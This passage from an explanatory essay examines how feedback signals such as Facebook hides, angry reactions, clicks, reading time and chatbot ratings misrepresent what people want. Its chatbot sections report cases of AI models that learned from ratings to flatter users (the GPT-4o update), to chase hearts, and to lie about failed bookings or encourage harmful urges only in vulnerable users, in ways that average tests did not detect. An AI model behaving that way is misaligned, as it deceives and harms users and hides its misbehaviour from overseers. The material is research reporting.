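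In the most recent of these studies, *Teaching is a Process*, Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026) showed 34 people videos of a cleaning robot and a robot arm at early, middle and late stages of learning, and asked how they would help. Some chose to hold back because they wanted the robot to explore by itself, others because they thought it had mastered the task, and one because they had run out of ideas ("I have reached the end of my wisdom").

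These people described what they would do but never trained a robot, so their real habits might differ. But some of the trainers in the dog experiments described similar shifts. One ignored mistakes at first because the dog was new to the task, then began punishing them once it had learned. In about 15% of sessions in the first study, the trainer's habit differed between the first and second halves. I-SABL estimates one pair of silence probabilities for the whole session, so for these trainers it would average two habits and could misinterpret the silences in both halves.

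## Hides, angry reactions and clicks on online feeds

Most of the dog trainers used the reward and punishment keys as labelled. Facebook's "hide" button was also clearly labelled, but by 2015 some people were pressing it on almost every post, including posts they had liked. Facebook noticed these people and changed how it interpreted their hides.

### People who hid almost everything

Facebook cannot show people everything their friends post, so it ranks the posts. In *Who Controls Your Facebook Feed*, a report for Slate, Will Oremus (2016) describes software that predicted how likely a person was to click, like, comment on, share or hide each post, and combined these predictions into one score. Facebook took a hide as strong evidence that the person wanted fewer posts of that kind, and its formula gave everyone's hides the same value.

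In July 2015, two Facebook employees, Tas and Wang, announced in *A Better Understanding of "Hide"* that Facebook would start counting some people's hides less strongly than other people's. Most people hid posts only occasionally, they wrote, but a small group hid a very large number, and some hid almost every post, even after liking or commenting on it. The change applied to this group.

Oremus reported that about 5% of users did 85% of the hiding, so the average person in that group hid over 100 times as many posts as the average person outside it. Only a small subset of the 5% hid nearly every post. Oremus explained that these "superhiders" hid posts to mark them as read, like archiving an email.

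Under the old formula, a superhider who read a friend's post, liked it and then hid it was unknowingly telling Facebook to show fewer posts from that friend. Tas and Wang reported that after the formula changed, superhiders saw more posts from the friends and pages they were connected to.

### Weakening the signal or reversing it

Facebook gave these hides less weight but did not count them as approval. Whether that was the right correction depends on how often a person hides posts they like compared with posts they dislike. The table uses invented figures to show three possible habits.

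| Habit | Hides, of posts they dislike | Hides, of posts they like | What a hide suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hides only what annoys them | 2% | 0.1% | dislike, by 20 to 1 |
| Clears away every post they see | 95% | 95% | nothing |
| Clears away what they read, scrolls past the rest | 20% | 80% | liking, by 4 to 1 |

Only the third person's signal is inverted, so reversing the sign would help only for that person. According to the published evidence, superhiders hid posts they had also liked, so a hide did not always mean dislike. But both the second and third habits would produce this pattern.

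The amount of hiding is more informative. Suppose someone likes half the posts they see and hides 95% of all of them. The most uneven split possible is to hide all the posts they like and 90% of the rest, or the reverse. Posts of one kind are then at most 1.11 times as likely to be hidden as posts of the other, so a hide is very weak evidence either way. For people who hid almost everything, the evidence therefore supported giving hides a weight close to zero. Reversing the sign would have gained little and would have been a mistake for anyone who hid slightly more of what they disliked.

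Business Insider's *Facebook had to change its newsfeed* said that for these users a hide "no longer means that you don't want to see it". That goes further than Facebook's own statement, in which a hide was still a negative signal, but a weaker one.

People who hide many posts, but not nearly all of them, are harder to interpret. One may be archiving posts, while another may have a feed full of posts they can't stand. If Facebook discounted hides by frequency alone, the second person's complaints would count for less the more they complained. Facebook can use likes and comments to tell the two apart, because someone who often hides posts they have just liked is probably archiving. The likes serve as the anchor here, as the reward and punishment keys did for the dog.

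Facebook also had to decide how to tell whether the change had worked. Tas and Wang expected total hides to rise, normally a bad sign, because superhiders would see more posts and hide those too. According to Oremus, engineers tested such changes in a simulation, then on employees, then on a small fraction of users, tracking measures such as engagement, time on the site and advertising revenue. He wrote only that superhiders were "presumably" a little more satisfied.

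A year earlier, Facebook had made the opposite adjustment for people who rarely hid anything. In *Listening to People's Feedback to Show Better Ads*, Eulenstein (2014) announced that the company would treat their hides as a stronger signal and would not show them an ad if there was even a small chance that they would hide it. In testing, these people hid 30% fewer ads. Some drop was to be expected because the system was designed to avoid hides, and the figure does not cover ads that people disliked but did not hide. But for people who hide only ads that annoy them, fewer hides probably mean fewer annoying ads.

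Both decisions treat a hide as better evidence when it comes from someone who seldom hides. They change how much a hide counts but still treat it as negative. Facebook also began asking people why they had hidden an ad, since an offensive ad was probably bad for everyone, while an irrelevant one might suit somebody else. A similar question with "I've already read this" among the answers would have identified superhiders directly.

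### The angry reaction

In 2016 Facebook added five emoji reactions to its "like" button: love, haha, wow, sad and angry. From 2017 its ranking formula counted each of these reactions as five likes. Jeremy Merrill and Will Oremus reported this in the Washington Post in October 2021, using internal documents that former employee Frances Haugen had disclosed.

According to Nieman Lab's (2021) summary of their report, the company reasoned that choosing an emoji takes an extra step beyond pressing "like", so it suggests that the post made a stronger emotional impression. This is a reasonable argument about the strength of the feeling, but the formula also needed to account for whether the person was pleased to have seen the post.

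An angry reaction does not show what the reader is angry at, or whether they want to see more posts like it. Suppose someone posts a news story about a factory that has polluted a river. One reader presses "angry" at the factory and is glad to have learned about it. Another thinks the story is false and presses "angry" at the person who shared it. In the scheme from the first section, a measurement has a value and a target, and these two readers have the same emotion about different targets. A third reader may agree with the story and still want fewer like it in the evening.

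The formula counted all three as strong approval. With a like worth one point and an angry reaction worth five, a post with 100 likes and 40 angry reactions from people who objected to it would earn 300 points, the same as a post with 300 likes and no angry reactions. The signal was inverted for the people who objected, because each angry reaction helped spread the post.

Early on, Mark Zuckerberg acknowledged that people could use Facebook's reactions to show dislike, and an employee asked whether giving them extra weight would favour controversial posts over agreeable ones. In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news.

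Facebook changed the weights in stages. The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight* reports the first cut, in 2018, and Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* lists all the weights as of the end of 2020.

| Value in likes | Angry | Love and sad | Haha and wow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2018 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| End of 2020 | 0 | 2 | 1.5 |

Techdirt criticised the Post for a headline that contrasted five points for anger with one for a like, which could suggest that Facebook had singled out anger for promotion. In fact, all five emoji had the same weight, angry was the least used, and a reply to a post could count for as much as 30 likes. The criticism is fair, and it makes the case more useful as an example, because it shows that a feed can become angrier without anyone intending it if its designers treat every strong reaction as a good one.

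When Facebook set the weight of the angry reaction to zero, users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and they were as active on the site as before, according to Nieman Lab. Facebook's earlier remedy, halving the score of a post it judged to be bad, had worked less well. A few posts had scores as high as a billion, and half of that still put them at the top of the feed.

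These results concern the content of the feed and don't show how satisfied each reader was. Setting the weight to zero also discards the reaction of the reader who was glad to learn about the river. Some at Facebook defended anger on similar grounds, pointing out that it can lead to protest movements against corrupt governments. But the reader who was glad to see the story can still like, share or comment on it, so the loss is small. The reader who objected was worse off under the old weight, because pressing the angry button brought more of what they disliked. Similarly, in the dog-training simulations, ignoring an ambiguous signal slowed learning, while interpreting it as the opposite of what it meant usually prevented learning.

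### Clicks on articles people turn out to dislike

People click on an article before reading it, so a click mostly reflects what they expect from the headline. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quality Effects on User Preferences and Behaviors in Mobile News Streaming*, measured how much people's opinions of an article change after they read it.

In one study, researchers took articles from a popular Chinese news app, and three experts labelled each one as high or low quality based on its credibility, content, writing and headline. Thirty-two volunteers then browsed four lists of 15 articles on a phone, reading whatever they liked. When volunteers clicked on an article, they first rated how much they expected to like it, then rated it again after reading it and once more at the end of the list. The low-quality and high-quality articles had the same spread of topics and positions, so neither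 kind had an advantage from being nearer the top.

The volunteers clicked on 209 of the 576 low-quality articles they were shown (36%) and 422 of the 1,344 high-quality ones (31%). Lu and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the low-quality articles' more persuasive headlines. When they clicked, volunteers already expected to like the low-quality articles less, by about a third of a standard deviation. After reading, the gap grew to about three-quarters of a standard deviation.

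Interest in the topic made the problem worse. When volunteers cared about a subject, they were more likely to click on low-quality articles about it, and an article's quality also had a bigger effect on how much they liked it. If a football fan clicks on an empty transfer rumour and is disappointed, the system records only the click, which makes it more likely to show the fan similar articles.

*The Effect of News Article Quality on Ad Consumption* (2023) found the same pattern of behaviour outside the laboratory and on a much larger scale, in 30 days of records from a news service covering more than 10 million sessions. Low-quality articles had a higher typical click rate than high-quality ones, but readers scrolled less far through them. The records contain no opinions, so they cannot show that readers were disappointed. The laboratory study did collect readers' opinions, and together the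 two studies make a good case that clicks overstate how much readers value articles with tempting headlines.

A tempting headline attracts many kinds of reader, so the system can correct for this error by learning about the article, whereas for a superhider it has to learn about the person. Lu and colleagues corrected for tempting headlines by adding the quality labels to a model that estimated preferences from behaviour, and its estimates improved.

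Clicks can also fail to match people's stated interests. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) compared the news topics that 698 users had listed in their profiles with the articles they clicked. Their clicks were concentrated on fewer topics than the articles shown to them, and it was partly predictable whose clicks would differ most from their stated topics. However, the profiles recorded users' most recent topic choices, so some of the mismatch may come from interests that changed after the clicks.

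### Reading time and repeated searches

If people leave disappointing articles early, the time they spend reading should help to separate good clicks from bad ones. Search engines have long used this idea, typically counting a click as satisfying if the person stayed on the page for at least 30 seconds. *Modeling Dwell Time to Predict Click-level Satisfaction* (Kim, Hassan and colleagues, 2014) describes two searches that this rule gets wrong. In one, a person looking up a medical condition spent 55 seconds on a difficult page and was judged dissatisfied. In the other, a person looking for something to serve with chicken was judged satisfied after 19 seconds.

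The researchers took searches from ten days of a large search engine's records and asked judges to rate how satisfied each searcher had probably been. The judges considered about 83% of clicks satisfied, so the researchers removed satisfied clicks at random until there were as many satisfied clicks as dissatisfied ones. This left 3,204 clicks, for which guessing would be right half the time.

| Information available to the model | Accuracy |
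|---|---|
| Reading time alone | 57% |
| Page topic, difficulty and details of the search, without reading time | 74% |
| The same, plus reading time | 74% |
| The same, plus how typical that reading time was for satisfied and dissatisfied clicks on similar pages | 81% |

Reading time alone was barely better than guessing at predicting whether a click satisfied the reader, and adding the number of seconds to the other information made no significant difference. Reading time became useful once the model compared it with the norm for that kind of page. Readers were more likely to be satisfied than dissatisfied with a click only after about 160 seconds on easy pages and more than 200 seconds on difficult ones.

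Kim and colleagues adjusted the threshold for the page but used the same one for slow and fast readers, although earlier research they cite had found that reading time varies between users. The judges had to guess from the search and the page whether a searcher was satisfied, so they may also have missed people who were satisfied in an unusual way.

Facebook's staff also wanted to know whether people who looked at a post for a long time liked it, even if they didn't press anything. Eulenstein, who worked on this question, told Oremus that there were reasons to doubt it, such as "scary or shocking stories that you stare at, but don't want to see". The same doubt applies to subject 3, who stared at a robot that moved too fast.

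Facebook paid a panel of people to rate the posts in their own feeds and compared the ratings with how long they viewed each post. Longer viewing tended to go with higher ratings, but the time mattered relative to the other posts in that person's feed. The company also had to allow for slow internet connections, because people waiting for a page to load seemed to be staring at it. It began ranking posts partly by viewing time in June 2015. The following April, it added the time people spent on articles after clicking through to them (Eadicicco, 2016, *Another Big Tweak Is Coming to Facebook*).

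Comparing the time each person spends on a post with their own average corrects for slow readers and slow connections, but not for someone who looks longest at what upsets them.

The number of searches is an even less reliable measure of success. In 2012 Ron Kohavi and colleagues at Microsoft described an experiment on its search engine, Bing, in which a bug gave people very poor results. Searches per person rose by more than 10% and revenue per person by more than 30%, so a team that judged the experiment by these two numbers would have kept the bug. People searched again because their first attempt had failed, and they clicked on more advertisements because the ordinary results were so bad.

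The total number of searches mixes a good sign with a bad one, so the researchers split it into visits per person and searches per visit. A good search engine should bring people back more often but let them finish a task in fewer searches. Kim and colleagues used the second part of this reasoning to label a larger set of clicks automatically. They counted a click on a result as a sign of dissatisfaction if the person then reworded the search.

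### What Twitter's ranking showed people and what they said they wanted

Social media feeds combine many such signals. In April 2023 Twitter's ranking relied on predictions of ten kinds of engagement, including retweeting, replying and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) asked whether this kind of ranking showed people tweets they said they wanted to see.

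In February 2023, researchers recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. A browser extension covered each person's screen while it collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw the two sets mixed in random order. For each tweet, they said how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

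The second set matters because people choose whom to follow. If someone follows angry commentators, their feed may be angry partly because of that choice. A difference between the two sets shows what the ranking added.

| Outcome | Difference made by the ranking, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Wants to see tweets like it (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Wants to see tweets like it (political tweets) | −0.18 |
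| Author expresses anger (all tweets) | +0.47 |
| Author expresses anger (political tweets) | +0.75 |
| Reader feels angry (all tweets) | +0.27 |
| Reader feels happy (all tweets) | +0.12 |

Overall, people wanted the ranked tweets very slightly more than the recent ones, but for political tweets they preferred the recent ones. Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the site, so time spent and stated preference conflicted for politics. One likely reason is that people reply to political tweets to argue, and a prediction that somebody will reply doesn't distinguish an argument from a compliment.

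For Twitter users as a whole, engagement was a weak guide to what they wanted and a misleading one for political tweets, but it did not generally mean the opposite of what they wanted. The results are averages, so they don't show whether most people were mildly dissatisfied with the political tweets or a few were very dissatisfied while others enjoyed the conflict.

Milli and colleagues also took the roughly 20 tweets that each person had rated and picked the ten that the person most wanted to see. These were less angry and less partisan than the ten that Twitter had picked. But nearly all of the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own political side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. There may have been few civil tweets from the other side to pick, since there were only about 20 tweets to choose from and Twitter had already selected half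 of them for engagement.

The study has other limits. It captured each feed at a single moment, and the participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. They also answered the same questions about roughly 20 tweets in a row, although the researchers excluded people who failed attention checks.

It is also unclear whether the effects last. The ranked tweets made people feel worse about their political opponents immediately after reading. But Milli and colleagues also discuss field experiments by Guess and colleagues (2023), which tested the ranking algorithms of Facebook and Instagram over two weeks to three months and found no significant effect on hostility towards the other side. Neither study could measure how ranking changes what people write. If angry posts get more attention, people may learn to write more angrily, which would make even an unranked feed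 more hostile.

### The case for using behaviour anyway

Chris Cox, then Facebook's chief product officer, told Oremus that the perfect solution would be to ask everyone which stories they wanted to see, "but that's not possible or practical". At the time, more than a billion people used Facebook every day, and the average user had over 1,500 posts waiting to be ranked. Facebook's paid panel had about 1,000 members. People leave behavioural signals on every visit without extra effort, but most never open the menus for adjusting their feeds.

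Behaviour can also reveal interests that people don't report. Someone may say they want serious news because it sounds respectable, but happily read about celebrities. Survey answers have other biases. People get tired of repeated questions, and those who agree to answer may differ from those who don't. On Twitter, people's answers favoured their own political side. Paying people to rate every post may change how they read.

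These are good reasons to keep using behaviour, but they don't justify assuming what it means. Facebook showed some users two posts and asked which they would rather read. The company would say only that its ranking matched their choice "sometimes". Its staff also learned that a like meant less if the person pressed the button before reading the post. They could learn this only by comparing what users did with what they said.

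Platforms may not lose much engagement by using survey answers. Adam Mosseri, who ran the news feed at the time, said that putting more weight on surveys and giving people more control had increased overall engagement and time on the site. This is a company's account of its own data, but it is consistent with the finding that removing the weight from angry reactions did not reduce activity.

The most practical approach is therefore to ask a few people and use their answers to interpret everybody's behaviour, as Facebook did with viewing time. This links behaviour to what people say they want, but only on average. Suppose one person in 200 is a superhider (an invented figure). A panel of 1,000 would then include about five of them, and the other 995 would determine how the company interpreted a hide. To find the five, the company has to look at individuals, as an algorithm described in a later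 section does for every user.

Facebook could identify its superhiders without a survey because they gave contradictory signals by liking and hiding the same post. Someone who stares at upsetting posts, scrolls quickly past pleasant ones and never presses a button leaves no such contradiction in the records. A system that ranks by viewing time can't distinguish that person from an ordinary user who is strongly interested in upsetting posts.

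## User ratings and replies as reward for chatbots

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings seem a safer measure of what chatbot users prefer than clicks or time spent looking, because most people who press the buttons probably mean what the labels say. But in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that flattered users, and said that a new reward based on these ratings had probably contributed to the flattery.

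A rating can fail in two ways. It may misstate what the person wants now. For example, a traveller who gives a thumbs-up to a chatbot that falsely reported booking a flight would change the rating on learning that there was no ticket. Or the rating may be accurate but conflict with the person's longer-term interest, as when someone is delighted with an angry message that a chatbot wrote for them, sends it, and regrets it the next day. Interpreting that rating better would not have helped, because the person really was delighted.

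### From a reaction to a training reward

During reinforcement learning, a chatbot writes replies to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and training makes highly rated replies more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the score combines several reward signals, including whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The weights given to these signals shape how the finished chatbot behaves.

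Users never see most of the replies a chatbot writes in training, so a company needs a reward model to predict how they would have reacted. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta built one for its chatbot.

1. The team chose a signal. Their candidates included thumbs, the mood of the user's next message, whether the user continued the conversation, and whether the user came back the next day. They picked the heart emoji that users can attach to a reply.
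2. They collected a million replies, and labelled each one 1 if it had received a heart and 0 if it had not. Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages receive a heart, so they raised the share to 10% in this collection.
3. They trained a reward model to predict the chance that a reply would get a heart.
4. They trained the chatbot on that prediction alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety.

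The team favoured hearts partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to be active in their second week. A rise of 10 percentage points in the share of replies with hearts went with 8% higher odds of staying. The team warns that return visits are much harder to predict from a single reply. Return visits are also ambiguous, because someone may come back to ask again about an answer that didn't work, just as Bing users searched more when the results were bad.

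The labels in step 2 treat silence as a zero. Someone who never uses emoji contributes only zeros, however pleased they are, so the reward model learns the tastes of people who give hearts. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) raises the same problem with copying text from a reply. A satisfied user may have no reason to copy anything, and some kinds of reply attract more reactions than others.

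Designers can also score the user's next message. *Human-centric Dialog Training via Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a reward that included the mood of the user's reply and any laughter in it, each with a weight of 0.10. *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system that adds at most 1 point for keywords such as "thanks" and "continue" and subtracts 1 for keywords such as "incorrect" and "redo". The system compares the result with a running average for that user. This helps with people who thank everybody, but the system still counts thanks as positive for everyone.

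### Hearts for saying goodbye

Meta tested two versions of its chatbot trained on hearts against one trained without them, with at least a million prompts each. The version with a small weight on hearts received 9.7% more of them, but its helpfulness score fell by about 4%. The version with a larger weight received 28% more hearts, and its helpfulness score fell by about 16%.

The chatbots also began to say goodbye too often. The word "bye" appeared in 0.72% of replies from the ordinary version and 2.8% from the version trained hardest on hearts. In one conversation, that version answered every line of gibberish with another goodbye. People often gave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one.

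Han and colleagues chose the heart partly because its meaning seemed unambiguous. It may have shown clearly that a user was pleased, but it didn't show what had pleased them. A user who sincerely attaches a heart to a farewell is probably pleased with the whole conversation, but the reward model credited the farewell.

The extra goodbyes can explain only a little of the 28% increase in hearts. If they had earned hearts at twice the average rate, they would have raised the total by about 2%. The more visible change was a cheerful, bubbly tone, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Many of those users may well have liked the new tone, but the test does not show whether it was good for them.

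### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI, the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI thinks that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. As an invented example, suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on predicted thumbs ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If thumbs ratings make up 20% of the total, the honest reply wins by 0.74 to 0.66. If they make up 40%, the flattering reply wins by 0.72 to 0.68, even if nobody decided to reward flattery.

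The thumbs data may not have been the main cause. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI said each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI published no test that separated their effects. It still considers thumbs data useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

Before the release, a small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and went ahead. The user trial relied partly on thumbs ratings. A model trained to earn thumbs-ups is likely to do well in a trial that counts them, so the trial was a poor check on that part of the training.

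OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". This suggests that the ratings accurately reflected what users liked at the time but conflicted with their longer-term interests. OpenAI released no figures on what users thought later, so the evidence for that reading is thin. It also acknowledged that flattery can make people uncomfortable or distressed, so some users may have disliked the update from the start but had their ratings outweighed in the average.

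OpenAI promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction and to let users choose among several personalities. It also added tests for flattery to its release process and planned an early trial for volunteers. It said that problems with a model's behaviour could now block a release even when user trials looked good. This change matters most here because it lets a tester's judgement override the ratings.

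### Simulated users who reward harmful answers

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used simulated users to test what happens when a chatbot trains on user ratings alone, which OpenAI's account can't show. They started with a small Meta model that had already been through safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. Training made highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. The researchers then collected new conversations with the updated chatbot and repeated the process.

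They tried four situations, designed so that a harmful reply could earn a better rating than a good one.

| Situation | What earned good ratings | What the chatbot learned | Problem with the rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | support for a harmful urge, such as drug use | to encourage the urge | sincere, but against the user's longer-term interest |
| Booking a ticket | an apparently successful booking | to lie when the booking tool failed | the user doesn't know there is no ticket |
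| Advice about a risky act | a pleasant first experience of the act | to leave out the dangers | accurate only about the short term |
| Political questions | agreement | to agree with even extreme views | sincere, though the harm is harder to define |

At first, every simulated user in a situation rewarded the harmful behaviour. Williams and colleagues considered this unrealistic for the therapy chats, since many people value hard truths, so they divided those users into two groups. One group was gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot and rewarded encouragement, and the other was independent and rewarded sensible advice. Even when only 2% of users belonged to the first group, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background descriptions. It encouraged their harmful urges and gave everyone else appropriate advice. The descriptions did not have to mention gullibility, as long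 as something distinguished the two groups.

To see why the training favours this, suppose independent users score sensible advice 0.8 and encouragement 0.1, while vulnerable users score sensible advice 0.2 and encouragement 0.9.

| Chatbot's behaviour | Average score with 2% vulnerable users |
|---|---|
| Encourages everyone | 0.116 |
| Gives everyone sensible advice | 0.788 |
| Encourages only the vulnerable users | 0.802 |

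The last two averages differ by 0.014, so a company monitoring average satisfaction would hardly notice the change. The chatbot trained with 2% vulnerable users also showed no difference on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Personalisation made things worse for the vulnerable users, as it did for subject 3 with Robovie II.

The researchers' remedies had mixed results. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data barely reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy chats, even when those examples made up three-quarters of the data. Removing harmful conversations with another language model before training worked better in some situations. In the booking case, it stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to talk people out of travelling, for example by questioning whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather.

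In the booking case, a company could check whether the ticket exists. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) describes a method of this kind that learns from the user's next message but gives priority to verified completion of the task. The method improved average results across nine test areas, although results got worse in some. The therapy chats have no such check, because no database records whether encouragement was good for someone.

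The study shows how training on ratings like these affects a chatbot, but not how many real people give them, because the researchers wrote the instructions that made the simulated users reward harm. They argue that the exact percentage of such users hardly matters if 2% is enough to produce harmful behaviour. Their argument is persuasive for a service with hundreds of millions of users, but real vulnerable users may be harder to recognise than simulated ones.

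### Approval and regret in conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is a study led by Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude. The researchers had a language model examine 1.5 million real conversations from one week in December 2025 and flag those that might distort a person's beliefs, replace their moral judgements with the chatbot's, or lead them to act against their own values. For example, a user might act against their values by having Claude write every message to a romantic partner.

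Severe cases were rare. Anthropic estimates that they occurred in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for distorted beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, the researchers compared the thumbs-up rate in flagged conversations with the overall rate. They looked at both conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distortion and those with signs that it had happened.

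| Type of distortion | Thumbs-ups where there was a risk | Thumbs-ups where there were signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | above average | above average |
| Value judgements | above average | below average |
| Actions | above average | below average |

Some people who sent their partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted later explained why they were unhappy, writing "it wasn't me" or "you made me do stupid things".

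The table's two columns describe different conversations, mostly with different people, so they can't show whether anyone approved at first and regretted it later. Such a change would be the clearest case of a sincere rating that conflicts with a longer-term interest. The researchers also used expressions of regret as one of the signs that a distortion had happened. People who have just complained are bound to give fewer thumbs-ups, so the low ratings partly reflect how the researchers chose the conversations. To show a change of mind, a study would have to ask the same people about the same advice immediately and again some weeks later.

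The result for beliefs is closer to the booking case. People who had accepted a false conspiracy theory, some of whom had ended relationships because of it, still rated the conversations well. Most showed no regret because they still believed the theory. Their thumbs-up reflected real pleasure but depended on a false belief, and they might well take back the rating if they discovered the mistake.

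Each rating also covers a whole conversation, so a thumbs-up may have been for another part of it. The researchers didn't know how the same person would have rated a more cautious reply. They acknowledge that the high ratings might reflect a lasting wish to leave some decisions to others. A person who hates writing emails may be glad, on reflection, that a chatbot writes them. The study measured the potential for harm, and only the user can say whether particular help was unwelcome in the end.

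The effect on training may be smaller than the raw ratings suggest. The researchers took one of Anthropic's reward models, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, and had it pick the best of up to 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to invite this kind of over-reliance. The replies it picked supported over-reliance about as often as replies picked at random. A reward model that combines several aims therefore need not make the problem worse, but this one did not reduce it either.

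### What a follow-up message means

Most users never press a rating button, but many write another message. Researchers disagree about how to interpret that message, as studies of WildChat show. WildChat is a public collection of conversations from people who used OpenAI's models for free in return for sharing their logs.

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, count a related follow-up question as a sign of approval because they take it to show that the person is engaged. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, give "Could you provide more details?" as an example of a dissatisfied user's reply. Both readings can be right, since a student who has understood the first half of an explanation may ask for more out of interest, while another may ask because the explanation left out the step they needed.

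The two teams also report very different proportions. Peng and colleagues classified 17% of follow-up messages as negative, 1% as positive and 82% as neutral. Jin and colleagues classified about 43% of the messages after the first as further attempts at the same request, with or without feedback, and fewer than 2% as positive. Part of the gap comes from their definitions, because adding a detail to a request counts as another attempt but isn't necessarily a complaint. Still, a chatbot trained on one set of labels would learn from many messages that training on the other set would leave out.

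Thanks are equally hard to interpret. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), which examines students' messages to ChatGPT, notes that short messages such as "ok thank you!" often come at the end of a successful exchange. But a student who has asked three times and given up may type the same words before closing the window, and a keyword rule would give that failed conversation a positive score.

People can also be satisfied with a wrong answer. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, analysed 100,000 WildChat conversations and found that in 79% of the chatbot's failures, the user gave no obvious sign that anything was wrong. *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026), which uses their definitions, describes one type, the "Confidence Trap", in which the chatbot states something false with certainty and the user accepts it. When Potts and Sudhof replaced the old replies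 with ones from three current models, there were far fewer failures, but most were still invisible.

Other users notice the failure and leave. In interviews for *Feedback by Design* (2026), people described restarting the conversation or trying a different chatbot. Inexperienced users were especially likely to give up, and some had not known they could give feedback. A system that counts silence as approval will therefore be wrong about beginners more often than about experienced users.

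Researchers can find out what replies mean by asking the people who wrote them. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (2026) uses conversations in which users had marked the ChatGPT answers that dissatisfied them, so researchers can study what those users wrote next. These marks serve as an anchor, like the payments in the taxi experiment. But the English data contain only 107 conversations and 824 user messages, too few to learn how each person expresses dissatisfaction.

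### Learning from replies and a user's history

A reply often contains more information than a score. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) gives the example of someone who asks whether water is wet and wants only "yes" or "no". The chatbot answers with a full sentence, and the user complains that they asked for one word. The model then calculates how likely it would have been to write each word of its answer if it had seen the complaint first. "Yes" remains likely, but the rest of the sentence becomes much less likely, so training lowers the probability of those words. The user never has to give a rating, but the method depends on the model understanding the complaint correctly.

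Jin and colleagues added the user's history by having a language model read each person's past conversations and write a short description, or persona, of what that person likes. When a user had criticised a reply, the chatbot rewrote it using the criticism and the persona, and was trained to favour the new version. For requests without any criticism, the chatbot wrote 64 replies, a reward model scored them using the persona, and the chatbot was trained to favour the best over the worst.

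Users' preferences differ enough for this to be useful. Among 5,000 users, 50% preferred long, informative answers and 36% preferred concise ones. Another language model judged whether the chatbot's replies or ChatGPT's original ones suited each user better. The untrained chatbot won 38% of these comparisons, and the one trained on rewritten replies won 62.5% when it also had the user's persona. Ten human judges also preferred the trained versions to the untrained one about 73% of the time. But the language model and the human judges were estimating what the original users would like, and nobody asked the users themselves.

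A persona describes what a person prefers, such as short answers or formal language, but not what their signals mean, for example that they say "thanks" when they give up. The system used a single classifier to identify praise and criticism in everyone's messages. If the classifier misread someone's replies, the system could put the mistake into that person's persona and apply it in every later conversation.

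The researchers also had to filter the data heavily. Training on rewritten replies raised the overall win rate by 23.4 percentage points with filtering, but by only 2.5 points without it. They wanted to remove low-quality requests and harmful feedback, but they also counted "signals misaligned with common expectations" as noise. That could include replies from a person who means something unusual by them. Removing such replies prevents the chatbot from learning the wrong lesson from them, but also from learning anything about the person.

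### How much of the noise is really noise

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* that praise was a poor guide to quality. Users sometimes praised a chatbot for answering an improper request, or to coax it into breaking its rules. The researchers therefore concentrated on complaints, and trained a model on replies that a stronger model had improved in response. This helped on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

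Complaints can also mislead when a chatbot rightly refuses a dangerous request. Peng and colleagues found 572 such complaints in a collection of about 186,000 and corrected their labels. Their smaller reward model preferred a proper refusal in 90.4% of test cases with this correction and 28.5% without it. Leaving the labels uncorrected raised its score on harmless requests, where it should prefer an answer, from 72.0% to 97.0%, because it had learned to favour answering almost everything.

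A person who wanted dangerous instructions and complained about a refusal stated their wish accurately, although the researchers call such complaints noise. The wish conflicts with other people's safety, and perhaps with the person's own longer-term interest. Better methods for detecting what users feel would give such complaints more weight, so a company needs a separate rule for when not to do what the user wants.

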